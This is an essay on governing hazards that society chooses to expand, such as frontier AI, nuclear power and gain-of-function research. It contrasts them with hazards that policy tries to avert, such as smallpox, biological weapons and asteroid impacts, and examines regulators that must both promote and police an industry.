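# Governing a Risk That Society Is Deliberately Accelerating

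## What it means to promote a hazard or to avert one

An *averted hazard* is a source of serious danger that policy aims to eliminate, contain or prepare for, and that no constituency wants more of, such as smallpox or an asteroid on a collision course with Earth. A *promoted hazard* is a source of serious risk that governments or markets are trying to expand because of its benefits. Examples include coal, nuclear reactors, social networks and new financial products. The difference matters for regulation because an official who has to make an industry safer while colleagues subsidise it faces constraints that someone fighting a virus does not. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual promoted hazard because several of the people leading its expansion have publicly ranked its dangers with those of pandemics and nuclear war.

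### AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

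Investment in AI has few precedents, whereas nobody invests billions in making pandemics larger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the capital spending of five technology companies for 2026 at up to $828 billion, including data centres, chips and other infrastructure for AI. That total is approaching the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence in a year. Alphabet, the parent of Hassabis's company, accounts for up to $205 billion of it.

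Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see the money flowing into AI as one of the things that set it apart from other threats. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the book's website, points out that investors do not put tens of billions of dollars into superviruses and that supervirus engineers do not earn salaries in the millions. Nuclear power attracts investment, but reactors and bombs are different technologies, and private companies do not compete to build ever larger bombs. If they did, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the risk of nuclear war would be much greater. They compare AI to a reactor that earns more the further its owners enrich the uranium, until at some unknown level of enrichment it ignites the atmosphere. In this analogy, half a dozen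 companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and they cannot tell from their profits when to stop, because every step before the last one makes money. Many researchers doubt that AI has such a threshold, but the contrast in funding holds either way.

Nuclear weapons fit the contrast less well than viruses do. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) calculated in *Premeditated* (2026) that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19% more than the year before. Those governments want the weapons, mainly for deterrence, but do not want a nuclear war. Similarly, companies building AI want the technology but not extinction. A hazard's class therefore depends on whether anyone wants more of the source of the risk. By that test, nuclear weapons lie somewhere in the middle, because a handful of governments pay to expand their arsenals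 while most others have promised by treaty to do without them.

On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. They suspected that most signatories did not believe this and expected the danger only after some further scientific advance. But a company that shut down alone would leave its competitors running, so continuing to operate does not prove bad faith. Their argument that the future of AI is within collective control, perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, has held up better. Unlike the spread of a virus, the development of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of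 its time) requires investors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry about AI, has since argued that the size of AI's expected benefits is a reason to treat it differently from a plague. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who is also in danger without it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them.

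In his simplest model, people now alive have on average 40 years left. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%.

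Nearly all of that result comes from the assumed 1,400 years of life. If success brought 60 years instead, the same calculation would tolerate a risk of only one in three. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the model, and notes that if they are included, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. In his more elaborate models, where safety improves with time, the best course is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still considers this a case for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The disagreement is about how large the benefit and the risk are, and about whose interests count. There is no such disagreement about smallpox, because it has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

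### Four observable features

Motives are hard to establish from outside, but anyone can look up four features of a hazard. The first is who wants more of it, meaning which companies, customers or governments would object if it shrank. The second is the *default*, meaning whether people may lawfully proceed or must wait for permission while the evidence is unsettled. The third is the *burden of proof*, which usually goes with the default. Either the developer has to produce evidence of safety or the regulator has to produce evidence of harm. The fourth is whether officials and investors measure success by output or by harm avoided. The entries below are rough and describe the usual position in the United States and Europe.

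| Hazard | Who wants more of it | Default | Burden of proof | Success counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Nobody | Wait: laboratories need international permission to hold the virus | The laboratory | Cases avoided |
| Asteroid impact | Nobody | None, as there is no activity to permit | Whoever asks for money to search | Objects found in time |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine governments | Closed to most states, open to those already armed | Unarmed states, under inspection | Attacks deterred |
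| Nuclear power | Utilities, some governments | Wait for a licence | Developer | Electricity, and accidents avoided |
| New medicines | Patients, drug companies | Wait for approval | Developer | Cures and sales, and injuries avoided |
| Fossil fuels | Producers, consumers, many governments | Proceed, with local permits | Mostly the regulator | Output and price |
| New financial products | Banks and their clients | Mostly proceed | Mostly the regulator | Trading volume |
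| Social media | Users, advertisers, investors | Proceed | The regulator or the injured user | Users and revenue |
| Frontier AI | Developers, investors, governments | Mostly proceed | Mostly the regulator | Capability and revenue |

Smallpox and social media are near opposite ends of a scale, and the cases in between combine features of both. Patients and drug companies badly want new medicines, yet a company may not sell one until it has shown evidence of safety, so strong demand does not by itself determine whether a product is allowed by default. Nuclear power has been a similarly mixed case from the start. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI policy, describes the American Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Atoms for Peace programme as attempts to reconcile the promise of cheap, abundant energy with fears of reactor accidents and the spread of weapons.

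A society can also move from promoting a hazard to averting it, or back. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase out its reactors and repealed it in 2025. Asbestos was once a favoured building material and is now banned in much of the world. Public knowledge of the harm changed, as did the balance between the people who wanted asbestos and the people who wanted it gone, while the mineral itself stayed the same.

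That balance can matter more than the technical difficulty of the problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses fossil fuels as an example, arguing that everyone knows we need to stop burning them and renewables are cheaper, but the barriers are social, economic and political, including vested interests. This goes too far as a general account, because cheap solar power does not yet fly airliners or make most of the world's steel, and some of the resistance comes from people who would lose something useful to them. The benefits of AI may also reduce opposition to it. A writer in the British magazine New Humanist suggested in 2025 that they help explain why fear of superintelligence has produced so little protest compared with climate change and nuclear war, because few people will march against something that might one day cure a relative.

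Demand also limits how far methods of controlling one hazard can be applied to another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that nuclear models dominate proposals for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It also notes that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. The comparison can still be instructive, as the review maintains, but nuclear weapons inspectors do not have to consider millions of customers who are happy with the technology being controlled.

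### How carefully, and how much

A person who drives across town gets the benefit of the trip, but pedestrians along the way bear part of the risk. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who carry out or buy the activity. The driver can reduce it by slowing down and watching the road, which raises the *care level*, or how carefully someone drives. The driver can also make fewer trips, which lowers the *activity level*, or how much someone drives, however carefully.

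The care level and the activity level can have very different effects on the number of deaths. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the US Federal Highway Administration, lists 36 deaths for 1900, when Americans drove about 100 million miles. In *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The death rate per mile had fallen by a factor of about 33, but yearly deaths had risen about a thousandfold because Americans were driving more than 30,000 times as far.

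The same pattern, on a smaller scale, appears in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). Between 1975 and 2024 the death rate fell by 64% per mile but by only 44% per inhabitant, which implies that miles driven per inhabitant rose by more than half. (Better cars, roads and hospitals account for part of the fall per mile, so it reflects more than the care of drivers.)

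Those figures do not prove that Americans drive too much, since the extra miles also took people to work and to hospital. But in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) gave a reason to expect them to. In most places accident law rests on *negligence*, under which people pay only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Careful drivers therefore pay nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. This gives them a reason to be careful but no reason to drive less, so they will go out on a whim even though each trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Similarly, if careful taxi firms do not pay for the remaining accidents, fares stay low, passengers take more rides and more pedestrians get hurt. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays for it even if they took reasonable care, so fares would include the cost of these accidents.

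Legislators and courts seldom go that far. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applied mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Judges could in principle ask whether a trip was worth making at all, but they rarely do, according to Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, largely because they cannot determine the right amount of any activity.

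Promoting a hazardous activity gives a government another reason, a political one, not to limit how much of it takes place. A government that wants an industry to grow can accept rules about how carefully the industry operates, such as speed limits, chimney filters or safety tests for AI models. It will usually resist a cap on miles driven, barrels pumped or computing power used for AI, because it wants those quantities to grow. When officials want to avert a hazard, they start by limiting the quantity, often with a target of zero.

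The effect of leaving the activity level alone depends on the kind of harm. For road accidents, it means some additional accidents each year, which insurers can price. For rare catastrophes, the chance of at least one grows as the activity is repeated, and nobody could correct the rules after one that killed everyone. If care reduces the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10% after a hundred repetitions and 63% after a thousand.

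Promoting a hazardous activity may still be right. Expanding it is worthwhile as long as the added benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm, and with benefits as large as Bostrom has in mind, even a very harmful activity could pass that test. Some benefits also reach people who don't pay for them, as when one person's vaccination protects the neighbours, and markets then supply too little without public help. The harder question is what happens to the means of control once a society has decided to expand a hazard: whether the regulator can still refuse permission, whether anyone has to show evidence before harm occurs, whether the amount of the activity can still be regulated, and who pays when something goes wrong. Promotion need not weaken all of these at once. For decades, drug companies have had to wait for approval before selling a new drug, and their industry has grown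 under that rule.

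## How governments handle hazards that nobody wants

### Smallpox

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. The last death came a year later, from an infection that investigators traced to a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Since then, governments have tried to keep the smallpox virus, variola, in as few places as possible. Only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk, are allowed to hold it.

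*Smallpox eradication* (2019), a World Health Organization (WHO) report to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, sets out the rules for smallpox virus. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce live virus from its DNA, and no laboratory other than the two repositories may hold more than 20% of its genome. Scientists at the repositories need WHO's permission before doing any research with live virus. In 2018 an advisory committee assessed ten ongoing projects, and WHO approved them all.

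Anyone who wants to work with the virus must therefore justify doing so, and in principle so must anyone who wants to keep it. The Assembly decided in 1996, and again in 1999, that the remaining stocks should be destroyed. In a 2002 resolution, it authorised their "temporary" retention for research. By 2018, most of the advisory committee saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, except in studies already approved, but most still wanted it for work on antiviral drugs. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to review the matter by 2029.

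Thirty years after the first decision to destroy the smallpox stocks, both countries still have them. Even smallpox has a small group of scientists who want to keep it for research, and their case is reasonable. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) records that member states credit the research with benefits in outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. But these scientists want to keep the virus in secure storage, which is a much weaker demand than wanting more of it.

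Success means no smallpox cases, and there have been none since 1978. But case counts don't reveal near misses, so WHO also inspects both repositories, nominally every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that includes the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspecting the two repositories also can't detect virus stored elsewhere. In June 2014, 16 decades-old vials were found in another American facility, and six of them contained live variola.

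The arrangement has so far survived the withdrawal of one of the two hosts from WHO. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* (2026) reported that the United States left in January 2026 with its dues unpaid. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), senators warned that leaving made Americans less safe because WHO governs the inspections of both repositories. WHO's inspectors still visited Atlanta that April and May, and WHO (2026) reported no problem that needed immediate correction.

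### Biological weapons

Governments could confine smallpox to two buildings because nobody had the disease any more. They cannot do that with anthrax or influenza, which hospitals, vets and vaccine makers have to handle. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans purposes rather than substances. It came into force in 1975 and, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, supplemented a 1925 protocol that had prohibited only the use of such weapons. Under Article I, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, states may never develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

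Any country may therefore hold almost any other pathogen for peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory is lawful depends on what its staff intend and how much they make. The treaty has no inspectorate to check this, so a government that suspects another must gather its own evidence and can then complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added legally binding checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. No government was defending biological weapons, but objections from related interests in biotechnology and biodefence were enough to stop verification.

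Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on Biological Weapons Convention meetings since 2006, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026). He is probably right, but the claim is hard to check because the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining, and Moscow admitted it only in 1992.

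A working group has been trying to strengthen the regime since the treaty's 2022 review conference. It works by consensus, so a single state can block the result, and Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on about 93.5% of the draft report. But the draft's provisions on verification mainly call for more discussion in a further working group, and delegates were still arguing over whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

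### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Governments have no activity to ban or license when the hazard is an asteroid, so planetary defence consists of watching for asteroids, calculating the chance of impact and issuing warnings. A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within about a month, the calculated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. At that level, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, has to notify the United Nations.

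The asteroid was more than 50 metres across, according to NASA (2025), and several times larger than the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured over 1,500 people. It reached level 3 on the ten-point Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. It was the most threatening object planetary defenders had seen in twenty years. The Jerusalem Post's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's impact risk increases to 3.1%, highest ever recorded* reported that the probability of impact kept rising, to a record 3.1%.

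A rise like this is normal even for an asteroid that is going to miss. The first observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the critical date, and Earth covers a small part of it. Suppose, to simplify, that the strip is 100 Earths long and every position on it is equally likely. The chance of a hit is then 1%. If better measurements shorten the strip to 32 Earths and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3.1%. Further measurements will either raise it again or show that Earth is outside the strip, and the chance will fall to almost nothing.

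IAWN's *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4* had said at the start that the chance of an Earth impact might reach a couple of tens of percent by spring, but would more likely drop back below 1%. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put it at 0.004%. According to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026), a small chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained until new observations ruled that out too.

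The warning system worked smoothly partly because nobody had a reason to obstruct it. Officials had set the warning threshold beforehand, and three separate centres, two of them run by NASA and the European Space Agency, calculated the probability. No company would have lost a market if the probability rose, so nobody had an incentive to commission a lower estimate or to demand proof of a collision before astronomers could issue a warning. A manufacturer whose product had a 3% chance of destroying a city would have had reason to do both. Governments' interests might have diverged later if they had needed to deflect the asteroid, because a push that falls short can move the point of impact from one country to another.

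### Who pays

Even when nobody defends a hazard, few people tend to fund lobbying against it. Everyone gains a little from a sky survey or a stronger treaty, but hardly anyone gains enough to lobby for one. In 2005 the US Congress gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. When astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, almost four years after that deadline, they had found fewer than half of these objects.

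The Biological Weapons Convention is in worse shape. CBW Events (2025) reported that Russia's objections over how observers may take part had kept the treaty's annual meetings from doing any substantive business, so members had not properly discussed its finances since 2022. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, has urged states in arrears to pay what they owe. The treaty's small support unit has had to seek voluntary donations to help African countries that want to put the treaty into national law, according to UNODA. In the current negotiations, contributions to a proposed assistance fund were at first compulsory but were made voluntary to help reach consensus. Some delegations have only one person in the room most of the time, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes many as short of staff and money.

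Governments have avoided such neglect with chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2024) drew up a regular budget of €87.6 million for 2025, which covers verifying the destruction of weapons and inspecting the chemical industry. Biology is harder to inspect because the equipment in a weapons laboratory looks much like that in a vaccine plant. Even so, the contrast suggests that funding and verification depend on what governments originally agreed as well as on who lobbies for them now.

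### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists alter viruses or bacteria in ways that can make them more dangerous, to learn which natural strains to watch for and which vaccines or drugs to prepare. Supporters of this work, usually called gain-of-function research, see it as a defence against pandemics, while critics fear that an accident with an altered pathogen could start one. American policy has moved back and forth between treating the research as a benefit to fund and treating it as a hazard to avert.

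In 2014 the Obama administration announced a pause on such research with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine. The pause limited the activity level. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced it with a framework for reviewing projects one at a time, which returned to managing the care level. Under that framework the funding agency, in practice usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided which proposals were risky enough to need special review, then sent them to a committee in its own parent department. The people who wanted the science done were therefore the first to judge its danger, much as in agencies that must both promote and police an industry.

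According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had prepared for a broader policy, written in 2024, that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the order, he blamed the Biden administration for weak oversight and for approving funding through NIH. He also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

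The administration wanted to avert the hazard and promote the field it came from. In the fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused researchers of exploiting loosely worded policies to evade oversight. It also promised, under a heading about American dominance in biotechnology, that the order would not impede productive research.

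The 120 days ran out in early September 2025 with no new policy. NIH had meanwhile issued instructions on terminating or suspending the research, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the replacement to 28 July 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline. For an averted hazard, missing such a deadline errs on the side of safety because the work stays suspended while officials deliberate, but it also holds up researchers with useful projects.

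*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Projects that might meet that definition can get funding only after a new review body has examined them. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a shift in focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the possible consequences of an experiment.

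Scientists must now state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category. If it might, they and a committee at their institution must submit a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category. Scientists who deliberately make a false statement can lose federal funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their project raises no concern. These rules put the burden of proof on the researcher, as with smallpox.

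Two competent panels could disagree, however, about which research is dangerous. The definition covers work that could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote adds that reviewers should weigh these against any contribution to new medical countermeasures. Whether an experiment counts as dangerous therefore depends partly on how useful it looks.

The government has not fully separated funding from oversight either. The policy calls the review body an independent third party, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, officials may sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to the agency, which decides. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which should make them harder to ignore. The agencies had until October 2026 to establish it, and research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own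 committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the new guidance and review arrangements are in place.

The ban works through federal grants, so it does not cover everyone. Institutions that take federal money must report any such research they do with other funds, but the policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar controls. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, also remains allowed unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", although the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. The smallpox rules apply regardless of who funds the research, whereas an American company may still use its own money to work on enhanced pathogens, subject to existing rules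 on handling certain listed agents.

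## Regulators told to promote an industry and to police it

The National Institutes of Health funded research on dangerous pathogens and also decided which projects needed further review. Governments often give one agency similar roles in industries they want to grow. A *dual mandate* legally requires one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. American nuclear power developed under a dual mandate, and offshore drilling under something close to one. In both industries, the government split the agency after critics blamed its two roles for weak oversight, but has since moved partway back toward combining the roles.

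### Why effort goes to what can be counted

People often suspect that officials with a dual mandate have grown too friendly with the industry. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a reason why conscientious officials might neglect safety too. In its first example, a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores gives them a reason to drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Likewise, a factory worker paid a fixed sum per piece will make more pieces, but may make them badly or wear out the machine.

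In the model, a principal, such as an employer or a legislature, hires an agent to do several tasks. With two tasks, the agent puts effort *t*₁ into the first and *t*₂ into the second. The principal cannot see the effort, only a measure of each task's results that includes some random error. The agent receives a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate *α*₁ on the first measure and *α*₂ on the second. In the version most relevant here, how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂. If *α*₁ is higher than *α*₂, any effort moved from the second task to the first therefore raises the agent's pay without making the work more tiring.

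When nobody can measure the second task, *α*₂ is effectively zero, and any bonus on the first task draws effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the first task is easy to measure. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, as most teachers do.

Suppose an official spends 20 hours a week issuing reactor licences and 20 hours checking the designs. A licence for an unchecked reactor is worth little, so let the value of the work be the product of the two numbers, which is 400. Legislators then start to reward the official for issuing licences, and the official now spends 38 hours on licences and 6 on checks. The official works four more hours a week than before, but the value of the work has fallen to 228.

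Legislators could try to reward safety as well, but serious accidents are too rare to show how well a regulator is doing. In a country with 100 reactors, for example, thorough checking might halve each reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of five years without a serious accident anywhere in the country would be about 90% with poor checking and 95% with thorough checking, so legislators could learn almost nothing from such a record about how thoroughly their regulator checks.

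In the same model, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, and give strong incentives only to the person in the first job. This is an argument for splitting an agency that must both promote an industry and police it. Legislators can then press the promoters for output without drawing the safety inspectors away from their work.

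Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the model to American federal agencies. Congress cannot pay an agency a bonus, but it can reward or punish one by changing its budget or powers, or by calling its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber concluded that when two goals conflict, an agency will tend to neglect the one whose results are harder to measure. This can happen even when officials want what Congress wants and no industry has captured them. His examples include the Federal Aviation Administration, which has a duty to encourage both civil aviation and its safety, and the Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of its other goals. The timber that leaves a forest is easy to measure, while rare animals are often secretive and hard to count.

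Biber considers several remedies, each with a drawback. Congress can make the difficult trade-offs itself, but it delegated them to save time. It can split the agency, though the tasks are often too closely connected to separate. It can order officials to find better measures of the neglected goal, but those who joined the agency to pursue its other goal may resist. It can also bring in a second agency, either to comment on the first one's decisions or to block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for instance, reviews other agencies' projects for harm to endangered species. A veto is more effective than a comment but leads to more delay and litigation.

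Under this theory, an agency with both duties need not favor promotion. A reactor accident is much more visible than the electricity lost when a regulator doesn't approve a reactor. If legislators punish an agency only for accidents, it will tend to neglect the industry's benefits rather than safety.

### Nuclear power

Until 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran American nuclear technology as a military programme. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened the technology to private companies, which the AEC had to both encourage and regulate. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) quotes a commissioner who feared in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1957 Congress also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

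An early test was Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned for a site about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Before the review was complete, the AEC's chairman had already agreed to appear at the groundbreaking, which made it hard to believe that the AEC might refuse a construction permit. The AEC granted the permit. Years later, after the reactor had reached full power, 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies melted. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues think the popular claim that the country almost lost Detroit is wrong.

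The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was slow to approve nuclear plants even though its mandate was to promote the industry as well as regulate it. In the 1960s its licensing and inspection work grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half, and the average time to get a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities complained about the delays, and critics complained about the safety rules. In 1974 Congress assigned promotion to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

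Some of the AEC's habits persisted at the NRC. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. The commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key offices below the top. The NRC then became much stricter. It stationed two resident inspectors at every plant, and in 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

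By the 1990s, utilities were complaining that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforced trivial rules and punished plants that objected. At a Senate hearing in July 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its regulation on risk and performance. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new inspection system that grades problems by their importance for safety. The industry praised it, and so did the former director of the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry. Making the NRC a separate safety agency had not freed it from politicians who wanted more nuclear power, but in this case their pressure seems to have improved its work.

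Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which both parties supported. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mission Alignment* (2025) reproduces the section that ordered the agency to say in its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The statement also had to stay consistent with older laws, including the duty to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

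World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compares the agency's old and new mission statements. Under the old one, the NRC licensed and regulated radioactive materials "to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". Under the new one, which commissioners approved in January 2025, it protects public health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The new statement still mentions protection first, but it makes deployment the means of achieving it. That makes sense if reactors replace coal plants, whose smoke is harmful, but it describes a reactor inspector's job less well. David Wright, the new chairman, said that Congress had directed the NRC to be "an enabler".

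In May 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300*. Congress had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump ordered that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and presented this as what Congress had directed. He also set a target of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. He argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the downsides of doing so, and noted that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

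Much of the order concerns speed. The NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on extending the life of an existing one within a year. The agency charges applicants by the hour, which Trump argued gives it a reason to take longer, so the order limits the hourly fees it can recover. He may well be right, but a cap rewards fast work, and neither system rewards an engineer for finding a fault in a design. The order cuts staff overall while allowing the licensing teams to grow. It also reduces the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had objected to Fermi 1, to the minimum the law requires.

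Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, does harm in proportion to its size. That assumption is the basis for the rule that plants must keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Experts disagree about whether very low doses do any harm, according to Longstreth and colleagues, so a review is reasonable. The result matters a good deal for costs, because the present rule can require a plant to keep reducing doses that are already small.

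By 20 May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had completed 5 of 27 planned rules and proposed 7 more, according to its *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order* (2026). That year it finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors nearly two years before Congress's deadline. It also issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and renewed one existing plant's licence in under 12 months, a record. On 1 July it proposed a broad revision of its rules on licensing, safety oversight and siting. Trump had given it until late November to finish the whole programme.

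The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes itself as now "built for speed without sacrificing safety". It is easy to confirm that the agency is faster but hard to confirm that safety hasn't suffered, because a few years without an accident would be likely even if the risk had doubled. Safety and security are still the starting point for every decision under the agency's guidance to staff. The agency is also developing new performance indicators for timeliness, effectiveness and efficiency, though effectiveness is much harder to quantify than the other two.

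Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation promotes innovation in energy, want faster licensing but warn of "overcorrection". Too much restructuring can slow an agency while its staff learn the new system. Trump has dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear energy, fears the dismissal could undermine public support for it. Both parties now back nuclear power, and investors in a reactor need that support to last for decades.

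### Offshore oil

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after congressional hearings on inefficiency in managing the seabed. MMS leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, policed the safety of their rigs and collected the government's share of their revenue. Leasing and revenue collection, but not safety, went better when the companies produced more oil.

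In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions." The department moved revenue collection to a separate office that October, and a year later it gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

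*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a Harvard dissertation, examines whether the structure of MMS was to blame. Carrigan accepts that combining roles affects how an agency behaves, but he argues that critics overlooked politics, including pressure from politicians and the public to develop offshore oil. On this reading, MMS was lenient partly because the people it answered to wanted production. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure, and the one created later stayed inside the department that was leasing out the seabed.

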